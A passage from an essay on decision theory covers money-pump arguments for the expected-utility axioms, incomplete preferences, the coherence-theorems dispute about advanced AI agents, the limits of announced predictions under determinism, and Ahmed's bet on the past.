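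Here every choice that follows from her reasoning ends the trading, so she only needs to trust herself at points she can reach without a mistake. If she could reach the third offer without a mistake, she would be right to expect to take B there, so refusing C would have been a mistake. She therefore can't reach the third offer without a mistake, and similar reasoning rules out refusing the first offer. If adding a penny to every option never changes her preferences, a longer version of the pump makes her pay over $1,000,000.

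### Whether the cycle is at fault

One may object that the trader does nothing wrong when she pays. She cannot make her later self refuse both C and B, so A less a dollar is the best result she can secure. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational given her preferences, but he criticizes the cycle in those preferences because it is the reason she can't rely on her later self.

Brian Hedden has compared such cases with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose what is better for themselves and end up with a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. Neither need be irrational, so perhaps the trader's earlier and later selves are blameless too. Christensen similarly compares a bettor who changes her mind with a married couple who disagree. Treating earlier and later selves like separate people works less well for the trader, because she has the same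 preferences throughout, while the prisoners want different things. Gustafsson reasonably expects a person whose preferences stay the same to be able to coordinate with herself.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT), suggests another escape. The pump works only because the trader also prefers not to pay for nothing, so if she cares more about her cycle than about her money, she could stop minding the payments. She would then avoid a loss by her own standards, but only because she had given up one of the conflicting preferences.

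### From cycles to transitivity

A trader can avoid cycles of strict preference and still violate the transitivity axiom. Suppose she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but is indifferent between X and Z. Another commenter gives a money pump for this case. The trader starts with Z, pays a dollar to swap it for Y and another to swap Y for X, and then accepts a dollar to take Z back, because she prefers Z with a dollar to X. She again has Z but has lost a dollar. A trader with foresight might escape this simple version, as she did with the simple pump for cycles.

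Her indifference between X and Z also matters. If she couldn't compare them, an extra dollar might not persuade her to go back to Z. So Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness. His argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes the other three axioms.

Some philosophers reject transitivity because different considerations may matter in different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this view, which it attributes to Larry Temkin, with three cars. Speed might stand out most when someone compares the first car with the second, safety when she compares the second with the third, and beauty when she compares the first with the third. The trader similarly compares one pair of contracts by salary and the other two pairs by rank. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described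 option should not depend on what else is available. If the alternatives change what an option is like for the trader, its description should mention the change.

Broome's reply could make transitivity too easy to satisfy. If "C when the alternative is A" and "C when the alternative is B" can always count as different options, the cycle disappears, along with every other violation of transitivity. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This limits redescription, but it also makes his case against cycles depend on a judgement about which differences a rational person may care about.

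### A gamble in two stages

In Allais's hundred-ticket case, many people have preferences that violate independence. They prefer L2 (a certain $2,400) to L1, but prefer L3 (a 33 per cent chance of $2,500) to L4 (a 34 per cent chance of $2,400).

We can turn these preferences into a money pump by splitting the lottery into two stages. A clerk draws a ticket and announces only whether its number is above 34. If it is, the trader gets nothing. If it isn't, she chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing if the ticket is number 1 and $2,500 otherwise. Planning to gamble gives her L3, and planning to take the certain money gives her L4.

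Before the draw she prefers L3, so she wants to gamble. But suppose that once she hears her number is 34 or lower, she would rather have the certain $2,400. She can foresee this, so she expects the two-stage game to give her L4. If a seller offers her L3 outright for a dollar before the draw, she will buy it if it is worth over a dollar more to her than L4. Yet she could have had L3 for nothing by playing the game and gambling.

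If she answers that she would gamble at the second stage, we change the game so that tickets 35–100 pay $2,400. Gambling now gives her L1, while taking the certain money gives her L2, which she prefers. But the choice at the second stage has not changed, and if she would still gamble there, she will pay a dollar beforehand for a guaranteed $2,400 that she could have had free.

The argument works only if the trader makes the same choice at the second stage of both games. This follows from Gustafsson's principle of Decision-Tree Separability, according to which what it is rational to choose at some point doesn't depend on parts of the decision tree the agent can no longer reach. Once the clerk has announced a number of 34 or lower, it no longer matters what ticket 80 would have paid. The argument also assumes that she values a two-stage lottery the same as a single lottery with the same chances,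 and that she can compare the two options at the second stage.

### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen (1990) defended a solution called resolute choice. A resolute trader decides on L3 before the draw and gambles at the second stage because that was her plan, so she doesn't need the seller's offer. The same policy would protect the trader with cyclic preferences, who could decide to refuse every offer and then do so.

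Gustafsson distinguishes several things this might mean. The trader's preferences might change when she adopts the plan, so that she wants to gamble when the time comes. But then she has avoided the pump by giving up the preferences it was meant to criticise. Or she might prefer plain $2,400 to $2,400 that she gets by breaking a plan. Gustafsson holds that a rational person would be indifferent between them.

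That leaves a trader who still prefers the certain money at the second stage and gambles anyway. She acts against her current preference to follow a plan whose other branches can no longer be reached. Her defence is that people who can do this get results they preferred at the start. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on a discussion forum, objects that separability gives agents no memory and so rules out the sensible strategy of looking at the final outcomes and committing to a plan. That overstates the principle, because under separability the trader can still remember her plan, but the memory gives her no reason to gamble.

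Resoluteness does seem to help in some cases. A commenter on Thornley's post mentions Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue her only if he can tell that she will pay him once they reach town. If she is disposed to consider only what she can still gain, she won't pay in town, so he leaves her behind. The case shows that a disposition to keep to plans can be valuable. McClennen and Gustafsson disagree about whether that disposition also makes it rational to pay when the time comes.

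*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, an essay on what minds might develop into, borrows a different sort of example from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. Suppose an economy might face a flood. People who worry about floods spend money preparing, so if no flood comes, they have less wealth to influence what the economy produces. What the economy "wants" in dry years therefore depends on whether a flood was possible, which violates independence. Yet economies last and grow more powerful. The essay offers the example only tentatively, because its author doesn't know of a mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself from thieves or invaders. It's also unclear whether an economy has standards of its own by which it could be doing badly.

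### A risk that no gain can justify

Gustafsson admits that for continuity he has only something close to a money-pump argument. A real pump is hard to find because a trader can violate continuity and still satisfy the other three axioms. For example, she might always choose the option with the lowest chance of death and consider expected profit only to break ties. This violates continuity, because no sum of money would make up for even a tiny extra risk. But because she satisfies the other axioms, her ranking contains no cycles and her judgement at the second stage of a gamble agrees with her plan.

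She will spend her whole fortune to slightly reduce a tiny risk. Most people would find this excessive, but she gets something she values more. We can represent her preferences with two utilities, one for survival and one for money. She compares options by survival first, and by money only when they tie on survival.

### Options that the trader cannot compare

A trader violates completeness when she can't compare two options. Suppose she can have a Fabergé egg (A), the same egg with a dollar (A+), or her long-lost wedding album (B). She prefers A+ to A, but she doesn't prefer either of them to B, or B to either of them.

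She has what Gustafsson and Thornley call a preferential gap between the egg and the album, which is different from indifference. If she were indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one would make her prefer it. But adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle her choice between the egg and the album.

Many economists define preferences by choices, and on that view gaps seem impossible, because the trader has to pick something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but does not require her to compare every pair of options. Richard Jeffrey proposed the weaker requirement that she could fill the gaps without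 breaking the other conditions. The trader meets it, since she could, for instance, rank the album above both eggs.

Ruth Chang described a money pump for such gaps in 1997. The trader starts with A+. She may swap it for B, and then B for A. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both she has lost a dollar. Unlike a trader with cyclic preferences, she doesn't prefer either swap to keeping what she has. She might keep A+ or stop at B, and Gustafsson concedes that this makes the pump a poor way to exploit someone.

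He has a further argument that the gap is irrational:

1. By separability, taking A at the second swap is not irrational, because A+ is no longer available and she doesn't prefer B to A.
2. The whole series is irrational, because she ends with A when she could have kept A+.
3. An irrational series of choices must include an irrational choice, provided that her credences and preferences are themselves rational.
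4. The irrational choice must therefore be the first swap.

From this he derives a general rule that she should keep A+ rather than move on to a choice between A and B, which lets him construct a pump in which every step is compulsory. A commenter on Thornley's post objects that, for someone who can't compare apples and bananas, the rule would require taking a banana now rather than moving on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana. This treats the small risk of ending up with the worse banana as decisive. It would be decisive if apples and bananas were tied, but a gap differs from a tie because small considerations may not settle the choice.

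### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley proposes that the trader never take an option worse than one she has turned down. If she gives up A+ for B, she has turned down A+, so she may not then take A. She keeps the album and loses nothing.

The rule could conflict with her preferences only if it made her keep B when she preferred A. But she prefers A+ to A, so by transitivity she would then also prefer A+ to B. Giving up A+ could only leave her with something worse, so a trader who looked ahead would have kept it. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can use backward induction. Thornley argues that, under these assumptions, the rule protects her against every money pump for completeness.

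The rule violates separability, because whether she may take A depends on whether she once had A+. Gustafsson would reject it for the same reason he rejects resolute choice, but the rule is much less demanding. A resolute trader in Allais's gamble must refuse $2,400 that she now prefers, whereas here she only has to pick one of two options that her preferences leave open, and she has to settle that choice somehow anyway. The case for separability is weaker when her remaining options give her no reason to ignore the past.

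John Wentworth suggested that an agent with gaps should swap only for something she strictly prefers. That stops Chang's pump, but if she starts with A and could swap it for B and then B for A+, she refuses the first swap and misses the extra dollar. Thornley's rule had a different problem. Suppose the trader turns down X for a promising gamble, the gamble goes badly, and someone offers her a slightly worse version of X that is still better than what she has. She should obviously accept, but the rule forbade it. Thornley agreed that this was a mistake and limited the rule to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

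Another worry is that, as the trader turns down more options, she will come to behave as if her preferences were complete. Once she has turned down B for A, she must act as if she preferred A to anything worse than B. Thornley grants that enough past choices would have this effect, though it might take a very long time or never happen. Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), calls the effect "trammelling". He also gives a formal choice rule and proves, under stated assumptions, that agents with transitive but incomplete preferences can follow it without pursuing dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

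### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley's post addresses a wider argument that AI safety researchers have used to predict how advanced systems will behave. The argument's first premise is that certain theorems show that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't pursue such strategies. The conclusion is that these agents will be representable as maximising expected utility. Thornley argues that the first premise is false because none of the cited theorems supports it.

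| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they meet the four axioms | It has no bearing on domination |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other sets of axioms | They have no bearing on domination |
| Dutch book theorems | Credences that break the axioms of probability allow a sure loss | They put no conditions on preferences |
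| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It has no bearing on preferences or domination |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a chance | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness, the axiom most in need of a defence. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities and overlooked completeness. Gustafsson's money pumps don't rescue the premise, because they are arguments with substantial assumptions, such as separability.

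Several commenters disliked the title. One pointed out that the theorems are real and concern coherence in an ordinary sense, and compared the post to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions can be questioned. Thornley was happy to let people use the term as they liked, but maintained that the first premise was still false. That seems right, and it means the dispute over the title matters little.

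Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers the post criticises, tried to supply the missing theorem. He used the ordinary money pump to argue for transitivity. For completeness, he said he would swap any two options the agent couldn't compare in whichever direction helped the pump, and the agent would have no grounds to object. He relied on the complete class theorem for the rest of the argument. Thornley answered that the first pump rules out only cycles, and that an agent who remembers what it turned down does have grounds to object to the swaps.

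Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but not dominated, and added that an agent can be dominated by turning down free money as well as by giving money away. Thornley replied that one can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. Another commenter pointed out that an agent who can't compare an apple with a banana may still gladly swap the apple for a banana and $10,000. Gaps can be narrow, so an agent with gaps in its preferences need not refuse every good offer.

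The most constructive suggestion was a weaker theorem. An agent with transitive but incomplete preferences might behave as though it had a set of utility functions, and prefer one option to another only when every function in the set gave the first a higher value. Thornley thought this roughly matched a known result. If so, much of the structure of expected utility survives without completeness.

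Gaps might still put an agent at a disadvantage. A commenter noted that the agent needs memory to track what it has turned down, and might do better to use that memory for something else. The objection has some force against any physical agent, because its memory is limited. However, the commenter did not estimate how large the disadvantage would be, and working out a complete ranking would also take considerable computation.

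Predicting what an artificial agent will do also differs from criticising it. A critic must assume that the trader knows which offers are coming, since otherwise her loss may not be her fault. A real system often won't know, and Thornley came to doubt that predictions should rely on this assumption. Without it, simple money pumps work again, so advanced systems might have more reason to become transitive than his post suggested. He added that complete preferences don't protect an agent from unforeseen trades either. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales concludes that the argument that advanced systems will avoid exploitation and therefore maximise expected utility fails, though he thinks the way it fails helps show how to model them.

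### What a critic can say to the trader

The table gives the criticism that each argument supports, and the premises that the trader would have to accept before it applied to her.

| Condition | What the critic can say | Added premises |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | "You would pay for something you could have kept, even though you knew every offer in advance." | Each strict preference is worth some payment; she uses backward induction; separability; limits on redescribing outcomes |
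| Transitivity as a whole | The same, when she is indifferent between two of the options | The premises above, and completeness |
| Independence | "You would pay to stop yourself from making a choice that you can already foresee." | The premises above; transitivity; a two-stage lottery is worth the same as a single lottery with the same chances |
| Continuity | "You would give up any sum to reduce this risk slightly." | That such a trade is unreasonable, which she may deny |
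| Completeness | "You could lose a dollar without once acting against your preferences, so remember what you turn down." | None for this advice; to call the gap itself irrational, separability and the principle that an irrational series includes an irrational choice |

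## An agent that is told what it will do

A trader who reasons backwards from the last offer has to predict her own choices. This works because she has no interest in proving herself wrong. But a prediction of an agent's behaviour fails if the agent learns of it and then does the opposite.

Imagine a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red if someone types in "green" and green if someone types in "red". Ismael (2019) calls such a machine a counterpredictive device in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. If an engineer who understands the wiring perfectly has to predict the next flash and type her prediction into the box, whatever she types will be wrong.

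The wiring is as deterministic as a light switch, and a beginner could program a computer to do the same. Yet determinism seems to guarantee that a well-informed engineer could get the answer right. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object could calculate the whole future. Such an intellect would do no better than the engineer if it lived in our world and had to type its predictions into the box.

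### Why the announced prediction fails

Let P be the engineer's prediction and A the colour the box flashes, with 0 for green and 1 for red. She is right if P = A, but the box always flashes the colour she did not predict, so A = 1 − P. She can therefore be right only if P = 1 − P, which requires P to be 1/2, and neither colour has that value. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the same result as P = not-P and point out that more knowledge would not help her.

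Everything here is determined. Suppose the engineer types "green" whenever she can't find an answer that would come true. Anyone who knows this habit, including the engineer, can work out that the box will flash red. She can whisper "red" to a colleague and be right, but if she typed it, the box would flash green.

The announcement is one of the causes of the flash. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settle which colour appears, partly by settling what the engineer types. Determinism doesn't guarantee that a prediction that would be true if she kept it to herself will still be true if she types it into the machine. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that an observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict everything in it, but an observer inside it could not.

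Whether announcing a prediction makes it false depends on how the announcement affects the thing predicted. A box that flashed whatever colour the engineer typed would make every prediction true. If the box ignored her typing, it would flash the same colour whatever she typed, so she could announce the right answer without changing it.

### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even classical physics limits what a predictor can know about its own future. He argued that a physical predictor can't fully describe itself, since the description would have to include the act of describing. He also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that certain formal systems can't settle whether they are consistent, to argue that a computer couldn't predict whether it would later be able to tell if the information it then had was consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that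 a computer built to print an error message whenever it meets a mathematical question could easily predict that message. According to *The Open Universe*, a London Review of Books review of one of his later books, Popper thought that nobody could refute the philosophical doctrine of determinism, and he wanted to show only that it does not follow from science.

In 1960 Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist, posed a more personal version of the problem. Suppose a super-scientist examines a man's brain before breakfast and works out that he will choose porridge over prunes. If the scientist keeps quiet, he may well be right. But his calculation describes the brain of a man who hasn't heard the prediction. Believing the prediction would change the man's brain, so the calculation would no longer apply to him. MacKay concluded that the man is not obliged to believe the prediction until he has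 made up his mind, and he called this the logical indeterminacy of a free choice. He thought the same test separated voluntary acts from sneezes and blinks, which an observer could in principle predict correctly even if the person heard the prediction.

The argument shows that the man need not accept the prediction, but not that the prediction is false or that he could have chosen the prunes. A scientist watching from behind a one-way mirror may have correctly predicted his choice.

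Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that withholding the prediction from the agent wouldn't always help. If a person who wants above all to avoid correct prediction knows what information the predictor has, he can repeat the predictor's calculation and do something other than what it predicts. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none. Scriven thought this argument refuted determinism, if determinism means that we could in principle infer every event in advance. He preferred to define it as the claim that we could explain every event afterwards, which the argument doesn't affect.

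A year later Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the predictor and the avoider could both have as much computing as they need at the same time. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, including the avoider's own calculating, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's work, so how much computing each needs depends on how much the other does. They compare this to an arms race. Without Scriven's assumption, we know only that for every avoider there could be a predictor who outcalculates him, and for every predictor an avoider who outcalculates her, which doesn't imply that some avoider could escape every predictor.

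Their reply defeats Scriven's version but doesn't apply to the box. The engineer has to type her prediction before the box flashes, and the box needs hardly any computing power to reverse it. Even if she had unlimited time and a perfect calculator, the box would still flash the colour she didn't predict.

### Ismael on freedom and physics

Ismael, a philosopher of physics, uses the puzzle to ask what determinism implies about people. She argues that an intellect like the one Laplace imagined could not exist inside the world. In a Newtonian universe, however long a list of events up to this moment is, the pull of a massive body that isn't on the list may change what happens next. The list fixes the future only if we add that nothing else exists, and nobody inside the world can establish that by recording more events.

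Relativity strengthens the argument, because no influence travels faster than light. A flash that occurs half a light year from the engineer, at what she counts as the present, can't have affected her yet, but it will reach her in six months and may affect what she does in a year. The events that could have influenced her up to now therefore don't determine what she will do in a year. One may object that the flash has already happened, even if she can't know about it. Ismael answers that relativity puts events in an objective order only when light or something slower could connect them, so "already" has no objective meaning here. In the abstract of a talk, *Laplace Meets Gödel*, Ismael (2024) claims that no such intellect could exist in the world under any theory, not only classical mechanics.

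But the engineer would fail even without distant flashes. The box sits on a table, and we could shield it well enough to know how it will respond to each input. She still couldn't type a correct prediction, because her typing interferes with what she is trying to predict. This would be true even if she knew the state of the whole universe.

Ismael also sees an advantage in this interference. If we ask a computer what answer it is about to display, any answer it displays is correct, so we could program it to display whichever one has the best effects. She thinks deciding is similar. When the walker asks herself what she will decide about the umbrella, she can't get the answer wrong, because whatever she decides is the answer. The walker may still fail to do what she decided. Someone who decides to get up at six should take into account how often she has managed it before. An agent whose beliefs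 influence their own truth also faces further problems when it has to work out what it controls.

The physicist Seth Lloyd attributes the feeling of freedom to the limits of computation, because in general a person has no quicker way to find out what she will decide than to decide. Ismael thinks speed doesn't matter, because a person who had a quicker way could learn the result and then do the opposite.

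Her book *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), which Evans (2024) summarises in *Architects of Our Own Experience*, also treats laws of nature as patterns in everything that happens, including our actions, and not as "iron rails" along which events must run. Similarly, *Hamlet* is a tragedy because of what its characters do, and no prior fact that it is a tragedy forces them to do it. On her account, causation requires the ability to intervene. Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas at a fixed temperature, but the formula doesn't make either one the cause of the other. Once someone pushes down a piston, we can say that reducing the volume raised the pressure.

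Philosophers who believe that laws govern events will reject the comparison with *Hamlet*, and the box doesn't help to persuade them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes the fear that the distant past controls our every move by physical necessity, and remarks that it makes no difference whether any demon can predict those moves. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the puzzle has any implication for the nature of determinism. That seems right, because the box isn't free and yet defeats announced predictions as reliably as any person could. Ismael's case for freedom therefore has to rest mainly on her account of laws and causes.

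### Taylor's starting point

Ismael begins with physics and looks for room for choice within it, whereas Jessica Taylor treats an agent that observes, thinks and acts as basic. Taylor defines consequences in terms of what the agent could do, and physics in terms of consequences. This reverses the usual order, in which physics determines what would follow from each act, and an agent is a system that selects acts by their consequences.

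She calls this account "critical agential". It is agential because it describes the world from an agent's point of view, and critical because the agent's beliefs are conjectures open to criticism, for instance for contradicting one another or what the agent observes. Like Popper, she pays special attention to falsifiable claims. If such a claim is false, the agent could do something that would reveal this.

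Suppose the agent considers the statement "I will take action A." It can make this false by taking action B, so the statement can't hold as a law for the agent. The same is true of "I will take whatever action the function f returns" if the agent can compute f. It computes f, gets A and does B, just as the box would.

"If I take action A, I will observe O" is different because the agent can't choose to make it false if it is true, but can find out if it is false by taking A. An agent can hold such a belief about each of its options. It will take only one of them, but it could expose any false belief by taking the action that belief is about.

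Taylor extends this to causes outside the agent. Only someone who can strike a match and see what happens can falsify the claim that striking it will light it. The meaning of a causal claim therefore depends on what an agent could do to test it. She compares this with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory, which defines causation by what would happen if someone intervened.

Physical laws are more general claims that an agent can test in the same way. In her example, an agent picks a height and lets an object fall from it, and a camera records the object's height to the nearest millimetre at every millisecond. If gravity is constant and we ignore air resistance, the height at time t is

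h(t) = h₀ − ½gt²,

where h₀ is the starting height and g is about 9.81 metres per second squared. An object dropped from 1,000 millimetres should be at 951 after 100 milliseconds and at 804 after 200. If the law fails for some height that the apparatus allows, the agent can choose that height and see the failure on the printout. It can't test gravity on other planets with this equipment, so the law that it can falsify covers only the apparatus. It must also assume that its readings really come from the thing it is studying, which Taylor calls a bridge condition.

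### An agent that runs on a computer

The harder case is a law that covers the agent itself. Let C be a computer with a camera for input and a motor for output, which keeps a record of all its past states. The agent can read the record and check whether C has followed a given program. It can also consider the hypothesis that it runs on C. Taylor gives two conditions under which this would be false:

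- There is a policy the agent could adopt, and a time t, such that the agent would observe one thing at t and C would receive a different input.
- There is a policy the agent could adopt, and a time t, such that the agent would take one action at t and C would produce a different output.

A policy here is a rule for what to do given what one has observed. If neither condition holds, the agent "effectively runs on" the computer C. Taylor adds "effectively" because running on a computer may involve more than this. An agent can effectively run on several computers at once, which allows for exact physical copies of one agent.

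She doesn't claim to have proved that all this is consistent, but she looks for paradoxes, starting with the most obvious one. The agent might seem able to work out what C will do and then do something else. Taylor answers that it can't finish in time. To find out what C does at step 1,000, the agent has to simulate 1,000 steps, and because the agent runs on C, C will have passed step 1,000 before the simulation ends. Ismael's reply to Lloyd suggests that this answer need not depend on speed. If the agent found a shortcut and acted against the shortcut's prediction, C would too, so the prediction would have been wrong.

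Suppose a much faster computer outside runs a copy of C and shows the agent the result in advance. The agent's action depends on what it sees, so the copy must be given the same message, and the outside computer must choose that message before the copy produces a result. If the agent always does the opposite of what the message predicts, no message can be correct. But if the outside computer keeps its result hidden, it can be right every time, and the agent's future is then open only from the agent's own point of view.

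Taylor next considers downward causation, the idea that a mental event causes a physical one. When the motor turns, both the agent's decision and C's output seem to cause the movement. To see whether they can conflict, she asks how the agent could intervene on C's output. At noon it might build a circuit that will force the motor to turn left at one o'clock. Its noon decision then causes the movement, and its decision at one o'clock, when it doesn't effectively run on C, has no effect. If it builds no circuit, its decision at one o'clock causes the movement, so the two decisions never conflict. This argument works if we accept her definition of causation, but someone who thinks C's physical state is enough to produce the movement will still ask what the decision adds.

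A critic may also suspect that the agent is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects and physics explains everything without it. Taylor replies that physics explains observations and that testing a theory requires someone to act, so anyone who denies that there are observers and actions gives up the grounds for believing in physics. This is a good reply to someone who denies observation altogether. But a physicist can accept that agents are real and hold that observing and testing are complicated physical processes. Even if we need agents to learn physics, physics itself may not depend on them.

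The word "could" in Taylor's conditions raises a harder problem. Suppose the agent believes that C follows a certain program from a certain starting state. Suppose also that this program, given its inputs, will in fact turn the motor left at one o'clock. The agent could adopt the policy of turning right at one o'clock whatever it observes. If it did, either C would have departed from its program or the agent would not be running on C. This problem remains even if the agent doesn't know that the program leads to a left turn, and so can't set out to contradict it, because the conditions concern what the agent could do, whatever it knows.

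One solution is to say that if the agent had adopted a different policy, C would have had a different program from the start. Taylor considered this idea in a later essay and called it "policy-dependent source code". The idea makes facts about the past vary with the present choice, which also causes trouble for causal decision theory under determinism.

### How much determinism she refutes

A commenter on Taylor's essay objected that her opening argument refutes a straw man, namely the claim that some known, computable function determines the agent's action. Ordinary determinism requires only that some function determines it, whether or not anyone knows that function. The universe might be the only computer large enough to run the function, in which case the answer would come only as the events happened.

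The objection is correct, and the essay now describes its target as "a certain strong formulation of naive determinism". Even against that target, the argument assumes that the agent can act on what it has computed. Another commenter pointed out that if determinism is true, an agent can sometimes, but not always, falsify a statement about its next action. A man with a compulsion may know what he is about to do and do it anyway. Taylor does show that an agent can't treat a function's answer as settled while still deciding whether to comply. An ordinary determinist can accept this, since it concerns deliberation and doesn't require the future to be open.

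Her case for combining choice with determinism depends on a different claim, namely that the agent can't know its action before it acts.

### Views from inside and outside

Taylor contrasts her account with Gary Drescher's in *Good and Real*. Drescher calls a deterministic system a "choice machine" if we can understand its actions as means to its goals. We can ask what goal an action served, and whether the machine would have achieved more by acting otherwise. He thinks these questions have answers even though everything the machine will do is "inalterably determined" once it starts.

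This describes agency from the outside, whereas Taylor starts from the agent's own position. She rejects the phrase "inalterably determined" because it describes the universe from no position within it, and from the agent's position the future isn't settled yet. She doesn't expect an experiment to decide between the two views. When asked whether her view was a form of idealism, she replied that it was subjectivist in the way Bayesianism is, and did not imply that everything is mental.

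In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues that an outside view can also make room for alternatives. He notes that unemployment is real even though it doesn't appear in quantum mechanics. If one taxi driver takes him to Victoria Station and another takes him to King's Cross the next day, we explain this by treating the drivers as agents who understood where he wanted to go. He argues that such explanations represent people as having several courses of action open to them. This can be true at the psychological level even if physics is deterministic, because many different physical states can underlie the same psychological state, and they may lead to different actions. A sceptic can reply that the driver is in only one of those physical states, which leaves him only one action. List thinks the sceptic is wrong to look for choice at the physical level.

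### Whose standards a criticism uses

Taylor ends her essay by suggesting that Bayesian probability and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms suit her account because they "propose coherence conditions on agents, which can be taken as criticisms". The rain bettor's credences would then be open to criticism much as a scientific theory is. The comparison is closer for credences than for preferences. Cyclic preferences aren't false in the way a self-contradictory theory is, so a critic needs something like a money pump to explain what is wrong with them.

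In a later discussion she claimed that conditions of rationality are "first-personal", because they concern what someone with a given perspective must believe to be consistent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms likewise assume that "you" are choosing between options. To apply them to another person, we have to guess what that person expects from each option. The dean who trades university contracts makes such guesses about the trader. He can list the trades without taking her point of view, but they are a criticism of her only if he is right about what she prefers and what she thinks she can do.

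Taylor also concludes that physics may be impossible to reconcile with choice if it describes the world from no point of view, but that the two may be reconcilable if physics too is first-personal. This doesn't follow from her claim about rationality, because an outsider can often discover what someone prefers and expects, and can describe the conflict between those attitudes without treating that person's perspective as basic.

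John Wentworth replied to Taylor that the first-person element was largely what he had been trying to remove. He wanted a meaning of probability that didn't depend on anyone's point of view. Defining probability as the frequency of an event in repeated trials would provide one, but many events happen only once, and he thought that imagining repetitions of them no longer really gave a third-person definition. For utility, he hoped to use selection. Evolution and markets keep some systems and eliminate others, and the survivors may behave as if they were maximising something. He later developed this into a research programme on "selection theorems", which are results about what kinds of agent selection tends to produce.

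Such theorems could explain why many systems around us are roughly coherent, but they would not show that an incoherent one had gone wrong. An animal could have cyclic preferences that nothing in its surroundings ever exploits, and selection would not tend to remove them. A person could also leave many descendants, and so do well by the standard of selection, while ruining everything she cared about. To criticize her in Taylor's sense is to judge her by what she cared about.

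Taylor left most of decision theory for later. Her essay contains no rule for choosing between options, so it doesn't resolve Newcomb's problem. It also describes only one agent, and she noted that it would need to account for other agents and the organisations they form. She has since called constructor theory the best-known way to reconcile physical causes with choice. Constructor theory is the physicist David Deutsch's proposal to state the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible. Herrmann's dissertation on naturalising decision theory addresses the same general task within academic philosophy. Nobody seems to have developed a complete decision theory from Taylor's account yet.

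## A bet on the past in a deterministic world

If determinism is true and the walker takes her umbrella, leaving it behind would have required a different past or different laws of nature. She can normally ignore this, because the differences could be microscopic and nothing she cares about depends on them. The philosopher Arif Ahmed designed a bet whose payoff does depend on such differences.

Billy offers Suzie two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. She must take one of the bets.

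| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie knows that Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false. But she is also certain of determinism, so she knows before she chooses how each bet will turn out if she takes it. If she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, the past caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1.

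CDT nevertheless recommends Bet 1. She has no influence over the past, so CDT uses the same credence x in P to evaluate both bets. Bet 1 is worth 10x − (1 − x) = 11x − 1, and Bet 2 is worth x − 10(1 − x) = 11x − 10, so Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever x is. EDT uses the probability of P given each act, which is 0 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2. It therefore values the bets at −$1 and $1 and recommends Bet 2.

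Ahmed calls this case Betting on the Past. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, an early version of an article he published in 2014, he argues that CDT is plainly wrong about it. The case has the structure of Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, but he thinks it is harder to dismiss. Many people would take both boxes even against a perfect predictor, but everyone he asked about Suzie, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. The defenders of CDT among them denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. The case also doesn't require a supernatural predictor, only that Suzie believes her act is determined and that it still makes sense to deliberate about it.

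If she takes Bet 1, she can at least say that Bet 2 would have cost her $10. But a bookmaker who repeats the offer can take a dollar from her every time. This resembles a Dutch book, except that her loss follows from determinism, not logic alone.

### What would have happened otherwise

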